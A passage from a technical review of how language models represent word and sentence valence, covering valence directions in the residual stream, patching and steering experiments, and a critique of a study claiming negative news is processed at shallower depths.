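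A rule learned from adjectives works for adverbs only after several layers. GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, shows the same delay. Its adverb accuracy stays between 47% and 50% up to layer 5 and reaches 95% after layer 11, though accuracy fluctuates between layers in both models. The early and middle layers appear to bring different kinds of words into a common format that one rule can cover. The embedding may hold an adverb's valence, but in a form that the adjective rule doesn't detect.

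Accuracy collapses at the last layer because that layer prepares the stream for predicting the next word, and a description of the current word is no longer much use. For this reason, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took their measurements in Llama-2-7B from the second-to-last layer. K-means finds only the largest division among the vectors, so its failure at the last layer shows that valence is no longer the largest division there. A probe trained with labels might still find valence.

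### First-layer valence in ordinary text

The movie adjectives are a narrow sample, so Tigges and colleagues also tested their directions on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They scored each token by how far its first-layer vector lay along a valence direction fitted only to adjectives. GPT-4 then labelled a sample of tokens as positive, negative or neutral, using 20 tokens of context.

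For the most extreme 0.1% of scores in GPT-2 small, the directions matched GPT-4's labels 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the method used to find them. The examples include nouns such as "joy", "misery" and "migraine", and names such as Walt Disney and Bashar Assad. A direction fitted to words like "horrible" therefore also picks out words that express no judgment but tend to appear alongside praise or blame, much like the names of flowers and insects in the older word vectors.

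The exact accuracies are less certain than the pattern. The 2023 version of the paper by Tigges and colleagues reports 78% to 89% for GPT-2 small, but the 2024 paper lists identical sets of five accuracies for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8B, so one set is probably mislabelled. The range is 81% to 93% for Gemma-2B and 68% to 91% for StableLM-3B.

These numbers also cover only the far ends of the scale. Most tokens lie in between, where GPT-4 labelled nearly everything neutral, and the test provides little evidence about mildly positive or negative words. GPT-4 could also use the surrounding text, which a first-layer vector mostly can't reflect, so some disagreements may arise because a word's valence in context differs from its valence on its own.

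The result doesn't distinguish the embedding's role from that of the first MLP. Tigges and colleagues describe their vectors as the "first residual stream layer", which could mean the residual stream before or after the first layer adds its output.

French text is an exception to the early availability of valence. When Tigges and colleagues applied a direction fitted to English adjectives to the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, the scores were sensible in Pythia-2.8B's middle layers but not in its first couple. They suspect this is because the tokenizer cuts many French words into pieces. Alternatively, the model may at first represent French and English valence along different directions. The Chinese result from *Emo-H2A* shows that an embedding matrix can hold valence for a language other than English, at least in a model trained on plenty of that language.

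### The first MLP as a second embedding

An MLP layer can act as a lookup table. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Mor Geva and colleagues, 2021) describes the layer as a set of keys, each paired with a value. The keys are the pattern detectors in the layer's first matrix, and the values are the vectors that the second matrix adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its key's activation.

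Unlike later MLPs, the first MLP receives input that contains little or no information from context. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. As *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out, its output therefore depends only on that token. Like the embedding matrix, it produces the same vector for "horrible" in every sentence. In GPT-2, the first attention layer runs before the first MLP, so the MLP's input can include some context.

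*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* concludes that the first layer is effectively an extension of the embedding, because models are extremely sensitive to its removal. But removing it also gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so this sensitivity alone can't show what information the first layer adds about a word.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) offers better evidence for GPT-2 small. It studies an attention head in layer 10 that lowers the scores of words that have already appeared. To describe how the head recognises a word, the study uses an "effective embedding", which is the first MLP's output when given the word's embedding. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, the head attends more to the recipient's name than to the giver's. When the study split this difference by component, the first MLP contributed the most at the positions of the names.

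So this head seems to distinguish names mainly by the first MLP's output, and less by their original embeddings. That makes sense in a model that uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings. A row suited to scoring "horrible" as the next word may be poorly suited to representing "horrible" for later layers when it has just appeared, and the first MLP can produce a more useful representation for those layers.

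This makes the valence clusters in GPT-2's embedding harder to interpret. They show that information about valence is available at the input, but later layers may get it from the first MLP's output instead. The embedding and the MLP output could also hold the same information, in which case removing only one of them would have little effect.

The effective embedding is incomplete even for the head it was designed to describe. In a sample of cases where the head was especially useful, *Copy Suppression* kept only the part of the head's input that pointed along the effective embedding of the attended word. Attention to that word fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median fall was only 0.06 when the effective embedding was replaced with a richer vector, taken from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker. No other words could have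 influenced this vector, so the improvement must come from the original embedding or from what the layers below the head compute from the word alone. If valence works the same way, some of a word's lexical valence could come from layers well above the first MLP.

### Words split into several tokens

Some words have no embedding row of their own. If a tokenizer splits "poor" into "po" and "or", neither piece is negative, and the model must combine them before it can represent the word's valence. Busigin and Pinter studied how Llama-2-7B combines pieces by artificially splitting words that are normally one token. They measured success by comparing the residual stream at the last piece with the residual stream at the intact word, near the end of the network.

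Their experiment separates attention from the MLP by comparing pairs of words that share one piece:

- **Same last piece.** "Po-or" and "err-or" have identical embeddings at the last position, so only attention can bring in the difference. Patching the attention output in the second layer closed 53% of the gap between the two words. The best MLP patch closed 28%.
- **Same first piece.** "Fo-lder" and "fo-od" receive almost the same information from attention. Patching the second layer's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and patching its MLP output closed 53%.

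Attention thus carries the identity of the first piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two. Setting the second layer's MLP output to zero lowered the similarity to the intact word from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same to the first layer's lowered it about as much. Zeroing any single MLP output beyond the fourth layer had hardly any effect.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models, but the number of layers needed to assemble a word varied. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama and Pythia, needed 1 to 5. This fits the French result in Pythia-2.8B, where valence was missing from the first couple of layers. Models with learned position vectors like GPT-2's needed 5 to 10. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examines the start of this assembly in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer.

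The embedding can't be the source of valence for a word split into several tokens, because that valence also depends on attention. But Busigin and Pinter measured the whole representation of a word, and a model might recover a word's valence before or after the rest of its meaning. They also tested only words that have a single-token form, so the results may not apply to rarer words that are always split.

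Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP doesn't retrieve words from a lookup table. When they scaled its output, the quality of the assembled word changed smoothly, without the sudden step they would expect from retrieval. But they scaled the output after the layer had computed it. If someone multiplied a vector retrieved from a table by 0.1, then 0.2, its effect would also grow smoothly. Changing the input gradually would be a better test.

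### The adjective and verb positions in GPT-2 small

None of these MLP experiments measured valence. The closest evidence is a footnote by Tigges and colleagues about the movie prompt in GPT-2 small. They write that their patching experiments show "no causal dependence on the output of other model components" at the adjective and verb positions. They found such dependence only at the second "movie".

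Taken literally, this would mean that the attention heads in the later layers read the valence of "horrible" directly from its embedding, and that the first MLP's output at that position makes no difference. That would be surprising in GPT-2 small, given how much the layer-10 head relies on the first MLP to tell names apart.

The footnote may refer only to attention heads. The patching figure for this task has a panel for MLP outputs, but its caption covers only attention outputs, which matter at the second "movie", and the residual stream, which matters mainly at the adjective and verb. Tigges and colleagues also say they focused "almost exclusively on attention heads rather than MLPs" and recommend further work on the MLPs. The footnote is therefore weak evidence against a role for the first MLP.

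The strong effect of patching the residual stream at the adjective doesn't show whether valence comes from the embedding or the first MLP either, because patching a word's early stream amounts to replacing the word. Two narrower patches would distinguish them. The first would copy only the first MLP's output at the adjective and verb from the positive prompt to the negative one. The second would change the embedding that later layers receive directly while keeping the first MLP's output unchanged. If GPT-2 small treats valence as it seems to treat word identity, the first patch should restore much of the logit difference and the second should restore little. If the footnote is literally true, the first patch should restore none of it.

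It would be useful to run both patches on Pythia as well. Its first MLP receives no context, so any valence it writes at "horrible" must come from the word itself. In GPT-2, the first attention layer could already have brought in information from a preceding "not".

### Giving a word a new valence

A model learns the valence of words like "horrible" early in training, which makes it hard to tell which weights store it. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the model on reviews that condemn an invented product, check that it now describes the product negatively, and then restore one group of weights at a time to its original values. If restoring the embedding rows for the product's name removed the negative valence, the fine-tuning must have relied on those rows. If restoring those rows left the valence intact but restoring the first MLP's weights removed it, the first MLP would be the better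 candidate.

Restoring weights in this way tests which of the changes made during training are necessary. Editing weights shows only where a change can work, and Hase and colleagues could rewrite facts successfully in almost any layer. The shifted embeddings of Kozlowski and colleagues have the same limitation. Changing a word's row can change how a model judges the word, but ordinary training might achieve the same result by changing other weights.

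Where training stores a new valence could also depend on the word. For a familiar single-token word, training can change one embedding row without directly altering how the model processes any other word. An invented name usually consists of several tokens that also occur in other words, and making each token's embedding negative would affect those words too. Training may therefore store the name's valence in the layers that combine its tokens.

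## The valence direction in the residual stream

Whichever weights give "horrible" its negative valence, later layers can use that valence only in the form it takes in the residual stream. If there is a valence direction, that form is a single number at each token position, which measures how far the stream $x$ extends along a unit vector $v$ in that direction:

$$s = v\cdot x$$

Positive words would have a high $s$ and negative words a low one.

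### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an older kind of network to predict the next byte (roughly one letter) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, with no labels for positive or negative. The network processed text one byte at a time and kept a running state of 4,096 numbers, called units. One of these units came to track valence. On IMDB movie reviews, a cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

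The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 during generation, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote complaints. Some of the complaints still contained praise, such as "Great little item."

A transformer's layers read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices that can mix all its coordinates, so valence may lie along any combination of them. The valence directions that Tigges and colleagues found do spread over many coordinates. Checking the coordinates one by one can find a unit, which is a single coordinate of the network's state, but not a direction that combines many of them.

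### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find the valence direction, all applied to the residual stream at the adjective in the movie prompt. Let $P$ and $N$ be the sets of positive and negative prompts, and let $a_x$ be the stream at the adjective of prompt $x$ after a chosen layer. Each method gives a vector, which they scale to length 1.

The mean difference subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one:

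$$d_{MD} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} a_x - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} a_x$$

Logistic regression trains a probe to predict the label and takes the probe's weights $w$ as the direction:

$$\Pr(\text{positive}\mid a_x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot a_x}}, \qquad d_{LR} = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Two methods use no labels. K-means finds the two cluster centres that lie closest to the vectors overall, and the direction runs from one centre to the other:

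$$\min_{c_0,\,c_1}\sum_x \min_i \lVert a_x - c_i\rVert^2, \qquad d_{KM} = c_1 - c_0$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the vectors vary most, where $\bar a$ is their average:

$$d_{PCA} = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_x \big(u\cdot(a_x-\bar a)\big)^2$$

The researcher needs labels only afterwards, to see which end is positive.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the model's predictions. It pairs positive prompts $p$ with negative prompts $n$, patches each from the other along a candidate direction $u$, and adjusts $u$ by gradient descent until the patches change the logit difference as much as possible:

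$$d_{DAS} = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_{(p,n)}\big[\mathrm{LD}(n\leftarrow p;\,u) - \mathrm{LD}(p\leftarrow n;\,u)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{LD}(n\leftarrow p;\,u)$ is the logit difference after the negative prompt, once its component along $u$ has the value from the positive prompt.

These methods can disagree. Suppose the stream had only two axes, valence and intensity, with "superb" at (1, 3), "nice" at (1, −3), "dreadful" at (−1, 3) and "mediocre" at (−1, −3). The mean difference is (2, 0), which lies along the valence axis, and logistic regression finds the same axis. PCA finds intensity instead, because the words vary three times as much along it, and k-means groups "superb" with "dreadful". So if PCA and k-means, which don't use labels, also find valence, then valence must be the largest difference among the adjectives. The choice of adjectives makes this likely, because they are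 all clearly positive or negative and fill the same slot in the same sentence.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions range from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction has a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. In Pythia-2.8B, the range is 0.70 to above 0.99. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods give noisy approximations of one direction. The similarities are lower in other models. In Gemma-2B, those between four of the methods' directions range from only 0.46 to 0.85, and in StableLM-3B the DAS and k-means directions have a similarity of 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees. A similarity of 0.30 is still far above chance in a space of this size, but "one direction" describes such a result only loosely.

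### Patching along the direction

To test whether a model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues applied directional patching to Pythia-1.4B. They patched the adjective and the verb in the movie prompts. The fitting set contained none of these adjectives and no verbs.

They also tested the same directions on real text from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of movie-review sentences with human ratings for every phrase. They kept the phrases that the model classified correctly and paired those with the same number of tokens, which gave 460 pairs. After each phrase, the model had to choose between "Positive" and "Negative".

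| Direction in Pythia-1.4B | Movie prompts: shift | Movie prompts: flipped | Treebank: shift | Treebank: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

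The shift is the average change in the logit difference, scaled so that 100% means its sign reverses and its size stays the same. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the preferred answer changes. Each number comes from the layer where the method worked best, which makes the results look slightly better. However, the random direction had almost no effect even at its best layer.

The DAS result on the movie prompts is suspiciously high. Patching along one direction shifts the logit difference more than replacing both words outright, which would shift it by 100%. DAS can overshoot like this because it searches for the largest effect. Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or push activations outside their normal range, and the subspace illusion is an extreme case of the same problem. The other four methods never use the model's predictions, so their shifts of 63% to 74% are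 safer evidence that the model relies on the direction. The test set may also have had only 22 cases, since every flip rate on the movie prompts is a multiple of 1/22.

The treebank result is more impressive, since the direction comes from a few dozen adjectives in one template and the phrases come from professional reviews. The two treebank numbers for DAS are consistent, because a prediction flips when the shift passes 50%, so an average shift of 47% should flip about half the cases. The other directions move the logit difference the right way, but usually by much less than 50%. Even with DAS, much of what the model uses to tell good reviews from bad ones lies outside the direction, or at least outside the patched layer.

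### Removing and adding the direction

Tigges and colleagues then removed the DAS direction from Pythia-2.8B at every token and in every layer, and tested the model on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDB reviews that it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. On treebank sentences, removing the direction lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. The model therefore depends heavily on this direction, and the loss isn't a general effect of removing one dimension.

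The ablation does not show exactly what the model lost, because it also covers the last position, where the model is about to answer "Positive" or "Negative". If the direction overlaps there with the difference between these two answers, the ablation could remove the answer without removing the valence of the review. Ablating the direction only at earlier tokens, such as commas, avoids this problem.

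The opposite experiment is to add the direction to a model's activations as it runs, a technique called activation addition or steering. Tigges and colleagues did this at the first layer of GPT-2 small, with a prompt that begins "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it." As they added larger negative multiples of the direction, GPT-4 labelled more of the completions negative, and the text stayed fairly coherent. They tested only one prompt, and they are wary of pushing the activations so far from normal. Still, the result shows that a first-layer change along the direction can override the opinion stated in the prompt.

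### Why transfer peaks in the middle layers

Directions fitted to movie adjectives tended to affect predictions about real reviews most near the middle of the network. Tigges and colleagues fitted a direction at each layer of GPT-2 small, three Pythia models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Gemma-2B and Qwen-1.8B. They patched treebank phrases along the direction at the same layer, added "Overall the movie was very" after each phrase, and measured the effect on the model's preference for "good" versus "bad".

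Tigges and colleagues argue that a trivial feature of the token embedding should transfer best in the first or last layer. They speculate that models form abstract concepts in their middle layers and that valence is most prominent there.

There are more mundane explanations for the peak. One is that an early patch leaves the word's identity in place, so any later layers that compute valence from that identity will partly restore the old value. A patch in the middle layers comes after much of this computation, so less of the old value is restored.

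Real reviews also express valence through more than adjectives. In GPT-2 small, for example, the adjective rule worked for adverbs only after several layers. Negation and other context also take some layers to have an effect. A direction taken from the embedding would miss these later changes.

A third explanation concerns the test phrases rather than how the model represents valence. The paired phrases have the same length, but their valenced words can be in different positions. Patching "dull" in the first layer may then give it the value of "the" from the other phrase, which makes it neutral instead of positive. The mismatch matters less once attention has spread valence across the phrase.

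Either of the first two explanations would refute the idea that valence is only a property of the embedding, because both require later layers to add to the valence they receive. The third would not refute it. Repeating the layer sweep on phrases whose valenced words line up would distinguish between them. All three are compatible with the embedding being one source of lexical valence. The fall after the middle layers is easier to explain, because by then other positions have already read the valence and the stream is shifting towards predicting the next word.

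Two studies from 2026 are consistent with the idea that a word's valence is available in early layers, while the tone of a whole comment takes more layers to assemble. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, derived a valence axis for Llama 3.1-8B and scored 44,728 English words along it, one at a time. The scores matched human ratings best after layer 6 of 32, with a correlation of 0.71. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell each pair of emotions apart in Reddit comments labelled by emotion. Their probes did best at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and at layer 27 of 32 in Mistral-7B. However, the studies used different models and measures, and telling anger from sadness requires more information than valence.

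### One dimension or several

DAS can look for several directions at once. It then patches along $k$ perpendicular unit vectors $r_1,\dots,r_k$ together:

$$a_{patched} = a_{neg} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i\cdot a_{pos} - r_i\cdot a_{neg})\,r_i$$

Adding a second or third dimension didn't improve results on new data in Pythia-1.4B, whereas it should have if valence needed more than one. The shift on the movie prompts was about 110% with one, two or three dimensions. On the treebank phrases, it fell from 47.0% with one dimension to 42.8% with two and 35.9% with three, and the flip rate fell from 53.5% to 39.4%. Tigges and colleagues saw the same in GPT-2 small, where more dimensions improved the result on the adjectives used for training but not on short stories about a character's mood.

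The extra dimensions evidently fit quirks of the training prompts. But those prompts contain a narrow kind of valence, so the experiment was unlikely to find a second dimension that matters elsewhere. If a model represented the quality of a film and the mood of a person along two partly different directions, DAS trained on movie prompts wouldn't find the second one, however many dimensions it was given. Tigges and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that their direction is only the main component shared by several more specific ones. A stricter test would be to train DAS on reviews, moods and news together and then check whether a second dimension helps on a fourth kind of text.

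They also found a direction $c$, for emotional charge, that represents valenced words, whether positive or negative. Combining it with the valence direction $v$ gives a positive direction $c+v$ and a negative direction $c-v$. Describing the geometry with $v$ and $c$ is mathematically equivalent to describing it with $c+v$ and $c-v$, so we can't tell from the geometry alone whether a model has one scale from bad to good or two separate signals. That depends on whether the model processes positive and negative words differently.

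Charge may explain a V shape that Choi and Weber report. They treated each probe's accuracy as a distance, so emotions that are easy to tell apart lie far apart, and drew a two-dimensional map from the distances. Neutral comments sat at the bottom of the V, with positive emotions along one arm and negative ones along the other. Human ratings of valence and arousal form a similar V, because people tend to find strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant things more arousing than neutral ones. The maps matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

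Choi and Weber also tried to count the dimensions of emotion in Gemma-2-9B, and found that the distances between 20 emotions spread almost evenly over about 17. In 16 of the 42 layers, however, one axis clearly stood out, which they think is close to valence. The count of 17 probably reflects the distance measure more than the model. Twenty points can span at most 19 dimensions, and they span all 19 evenly when every pair is equally far apart. The probes averaged above 90% accuracy in every layer, so most of the distances were nearly equal.

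For each of 27 emotions, Sun and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for neutral comments from the mean for comments with that emotion, then ran PCA on the 27 resulting vectors. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component alone correlated with valence at 0.89 in layer 4, and a combination of several components reached 0.97. With only 27 points to fit, a combination will always look better, so the higher correlation isn't evidence that valence needs several dimensions. Arousal did need several, since no single component correlated with it above 0.54.

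Choi and Weber cite a similar result for a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the first component of a set of emotion vectors correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. Affect therefore takes up more than one dimension in these models, but valence is regularly the largest. This fits the results of Tigges and colleagues, whose prompts vary little besides valence.

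### Steering with valence vectors

If the valence and arousal axes are separate, adding one to a model should not change the other. Sun and colleagues added each axis at every layer while a model answered 130 neutral prompts, and a separate program rated the answers from 1 to 5. Pushing along the valence axis raised valence by up to 0.75 in one direction and lowered it by up to 0.73 in the other. Both directions also raised arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22 respectively, as expected from the V shape. Pushing along the arousal axis raised arousal by 0.50 and hardly changed valence.

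Choi and Weber steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct between anger and joy at three layers while it wrote single sentences. Three people rated the tone from 1 to 10 without knowing which way each sentence had been steered. Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.29 and those steered towards anger 1.08. The anger sentences were mostly garbled, with coherence ratings around 2.4 out of 10, and swear words made up about 40% of their recognisable words. The experiment had no unsteered sentences for comparison. The model may write cheerful sentences by default, in which case steering towards joy did little.

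Text can change its tone under steering simply because the model becomes more likely to write certain words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment that excludes this. They had another model write short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as serenity, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. In seven open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, they took the difference between the average activations for the two groups at the middle layer and removed its overlap with the ten main directions of variation in neutral text:

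$$v = (I - U^{\top}U)(\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-})$$

The rows of $U$ are those ten directions. The study used the middle layer throughout, so it can't show that this layer works better than others.

In the main experiment, a model described visits to two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the text through the model again, adding the valence vector only at the tokens about one zone. They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so only the stored keys and values differed. These are the results of processing earlier tokens, which the model uses through attention when it processes later ones.

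In OLMo-2-32B, the preference for the steered zone rose steadily with the vector's signed strength over 160 runs. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. In the five models where the valence effect was clear, vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had weaker effects than valence. The valence effect in those models reversed when the question was which zone to avoid, so steering had not merely made the zone's name more likely as an answer.

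The two exceptions were Qwen3-32B, where only the question about avoiding a zone showed an effect, and Gemma-3-27B, which tended to reject any steered zone at high steering strengths.

Most models could still repeat the passages word for word after steering, so the vector changed the value they assigned to a zone without erasing the passages' content. The effect was about the same size when the passages described someone else's visit, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. The models seem to attach the valence to the zone, much as they attach the valence of "horrible" to a movie.

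Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through the training of OLMo-2-32B. The valence vector hardly changed after the model's initial training on text, but the hidden valence had little influence on choices until direct preference optimisation, a later stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They infer that this stage connects an existing valence direction to choice. However, the early version of the model also barely responded to openly positive or negative descriptions of the zones, so it may just have been bad at the task. Pythia-1.4B, which had no preference training, already uses its valence direction to predict the next word. Preference training therefore isn't needed for a model to use the direction, though it may extend that use to new tasks.

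## Whether positive and negative valence lie at different depths

A single valence direction puts "horrible" and "incredible" at opposite ends of one scale, which suggests that the same parts of the network handle both. But a model may instead detect good and bad separately, perhaps in different layers, and the scale may appear only because researchers subtract one from the other.

### One axis or two processes

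The valence direction $v$ and the charge direction $c$ that Tigges and colleagues found fit both accounts. If a word's stream contains an amount $p$ of the positive direction $c+v$ and an amount $n$ of the negative direction $c-v$, then

$$p(c+v) + n(c-v) = (p+n)\,c + (p-n)\,v$$

The left side describes two separate signals and the right side one scale plus emotional charge, but both are the same vector.

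The accounts differ in what writes $p$ and $n$. If different components write them at different depths, then in some layers the model should represent "rejected" as bad but not yet represent "accepted" as good. In those layers, "rejected" would be at −1 on the valence direction and "accepted" would be at 0, with neutral words such as "received". A probe could still separate the good words from the bad ones perfectly, so the test has to include neutral words.

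One such test comes from GPT-4's labels for words in web text, arranged along GPT-2 small's first-layer direction. Most words at the positive end were positive, whereas they should have been neutral if the model represented only negative words this early. Both kinds of valence therefore seem to be available from the first layer for single words in that model.

### Good and bad news in three small models

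The main evidence for two processes comes from whole sentences. In *Negative Before Positive*, Sohan Venkatesh patched the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. He wrote 100 pairs of prompts for good news and 100 for bad news. One good-news prompt is about getting accepted into a dream PhD program, the bad-news version is about getting rejected, and both are paired with the same neutral prompt about receiving an email. The score is the average log-probability of ten positive next words, such as "congratulations", minus the average for six words he classes as negative.

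Venkatesh copied activations from the good-news or bad-news run into the neutral run, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer with the largest effect for each prompt. The effect peaked at 53% to 66% of the models' depth for good news and at 14% to 27% for bad news. The two groups of prompts overlap, but his test statistics imply that the peak was later for a random good-news prompt than for a random bad-news prompt in 75% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the model and counting ties as half. His earlier blog post, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, also reports a later peak for good news in two of the models, with 50 pairs per condition.

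Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are distinct processes rather than two ends of one axis. He offers two explanations for the difference in depth. One is a loose parallel with the negativity bias of humans and other animals, which react faster to threats than to rewards. The other, which he calls simpler, is that words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect, while recognizing good outcomes requires more context.

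He also ran a "flip test" to rule out that the models respond only to the topic. A pair passes if the good news scores above the neutral baseline and the bad news scores below it.

| Model | Good news raises score | Bad news lowers score | Product of the two | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

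The flip rates almost exactly equal the product of the two separate success rates, so the test adds little information beyond them. Together, the two success rates show that the models' outputs respond to more than the topic. But a model that reacted only to the words "accepted" and "rejected" would also pass the test, and the test provides no evidence about depth.

### What counts as the peak

Bad news should lower the score, so the layers that matter most for it should have the most negative patch effects. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum patch effect" but does not state whether he took absolute values. If he used the highest signed value, the peaks for bad news would be the layers where it lowers the score least.

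The invented model used earlier to explain patching shows how much this matters. It treats positive and negative words identically, and its layer-7 head copies their valence to the last position. If a neutral word gives a score of 0, patching one position from a positive or negative run has these effects:

| Patched position | Layers | Positive word | Negative word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valenced word | Before the head in layer 7 | +3 | −3 |
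| Valenced word | After it | 0 | 0 |
| Last position | Before the head in layer 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Last position | After it | +3 | −3 |

At the last position, the highest signed value comes late for the positive word and early for the negative one. Venkatesh reports the same order, but here it comes from a model with no difference between the polarities. Absolute values would put both peaks late. At the valenced word, signed values would give the opposite order, with the positive peak early and the negative peak late.

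*Negative Before Positive* gives conflicting evidence about whether Venkatesh ignored the sign when he measured the peaks. He calls the size of the peak a "magnitude", which suggests absolute values. In the bad-news condition, prompts with larger peaks also had more negative scores (rank correlations of −0.49 to −0.68), as we would expect if he had ignored the sign. However, his heatmaps use a signed colour scale, on which the patches that lower the score most would look dark. He reads the bad-news maps as showing strong activity in the early layers.

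It is also unclear which positions the sweep covered. Patching all of them at once would restore the whole effect at every layer, so the size of the peak would match the change in score for each prompt. Patching only the last position should come close to this in the final layers. Yet for good news, the size of the peak and the change in score had rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.37. The paper doesn't link to its code, and the blog post doesn't settle the matter, so the signed peak is only a possible error in the method. Anyone with the code could check it by swapping the positive and negative word lists. A real difference in depth would remain after the swap, whereas the artefact would put bad news late and good news early.

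### Steering with good and bad news

Venkatesh then tested whether the layers he had identified contain a direction that can change the output. At each condition's typical peak layer, he averaged the difference between the news and neutral runs at the last token, scaled it to length 1, and added multiples of it to 50 neutral prompts.

Adding the good-news direction at a strength of 10 raised the score for all prompts in Llama and Qwen2.5-1.5B and for 92% in Qwen2.5-3B. Subtracting it lowered the score for 70% of prompts in Llama, 82% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 84% in Qwen2.5-3B. Because a single direction can move the score both ways, these results fit one axis at least as well as two processes.

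The bad-news direction worked less well. Venkatesh calls its effect "strongly inverted" in Llama, which may mean that adding it made the output more positive, or only that its curve ran opposite to the good-news curve, as expected. In the Qwen models, the effect was weaker and flatter. He still calls the early negative signal "predictably steerable".

We would expect weak steering if the search had picked layers where bad news has little effect, but it could also happen if the early peak is real. In the early layers, most of the information about a rejection should still be at the word "rejected", but he took the direction from the last token, which contains little of it at that depth. Scaling a small difference to length 1 would then magnify whatever else differed between the prompts.

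### The prompts and the answer words

An early peak for bad news wouldn't require a special detector, because patching a valenced word in the first layers amounts to replacing the word. The late peak for good news is harder to explain, though the way Venkatesh built his prompts may partly explain it.

Venkatesh's pairs differ in more than valence. When two prompts have different lengths, he pads the shorter one on the left so that the ends line up. In one set, the neutral sentence is about receiving biopsy results "from the clinic". In the good-news version the results were "completely benign", and in the bad-news version they "came back positive and I need further treatment". If we count whole words, "benign" lines up with "clinic", but "positive" lines up with "my". An early patch at one position would therefore garble the neutral sentence differently in each condition. The neutral sentence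 also receives a different amount of padding in each condition, which could change the result unless the model ignores the padding.

Another of the published pairs doesn't even share a topic. It compares regaining lost weight with completing a hiking trail.

The biopsy example also shows that bad news need not contain a distinctively negative word. Some outcomes are expressed as good or bad only across several words, such as a contract renewed "with a significant pay increase". No single token's representation can carry such an outcome until attention has combined information from those words. If good outcomes took more words to express than bad ones, their signal could peak in a later layer for that reason alone.

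The answer words are also a problem. Venkatesh classes "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry" as negative, but only "sorry" clearly suits bad news. A low score can therefore mean indifference. When he used words such as "unfortunately" and "sadly" instead, the average effect of bad news in Qwen2.5-3B more than doubled, from −9.2 to −20.2, while the effect of good news changed only from +7.0 to +6.3. He checked the alternative lists on the final scores but doesn't report repeating the layer sweep with them. In *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, he acknowledges that the score may capture negative responses better than positive ones.

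### Other comparisons by depth

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports nearly the opposite order, using a different measure. Hollowell used stories to extract emotion vectors from Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, in base and tuned versions. At each layer, he applied the logit lens to each vector and checked how highly the emotion's own word ranked among 256,000 tokens. The comparison covered 50 positive and 87 negative words.

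After the first layer of the 2B and 9B models, the median rank was between 1,000 and 1,900 for positive words and between 6,700 and 11,300 for negative ones. Positive words still ranked higher after controlling for word frequency. In the 27B models, neither group reached the top 10,000 until about halfway through the layers, and positive words reached it one or two layers before negative ones. By the last layer, negative words ranked slightly higher in all six models.

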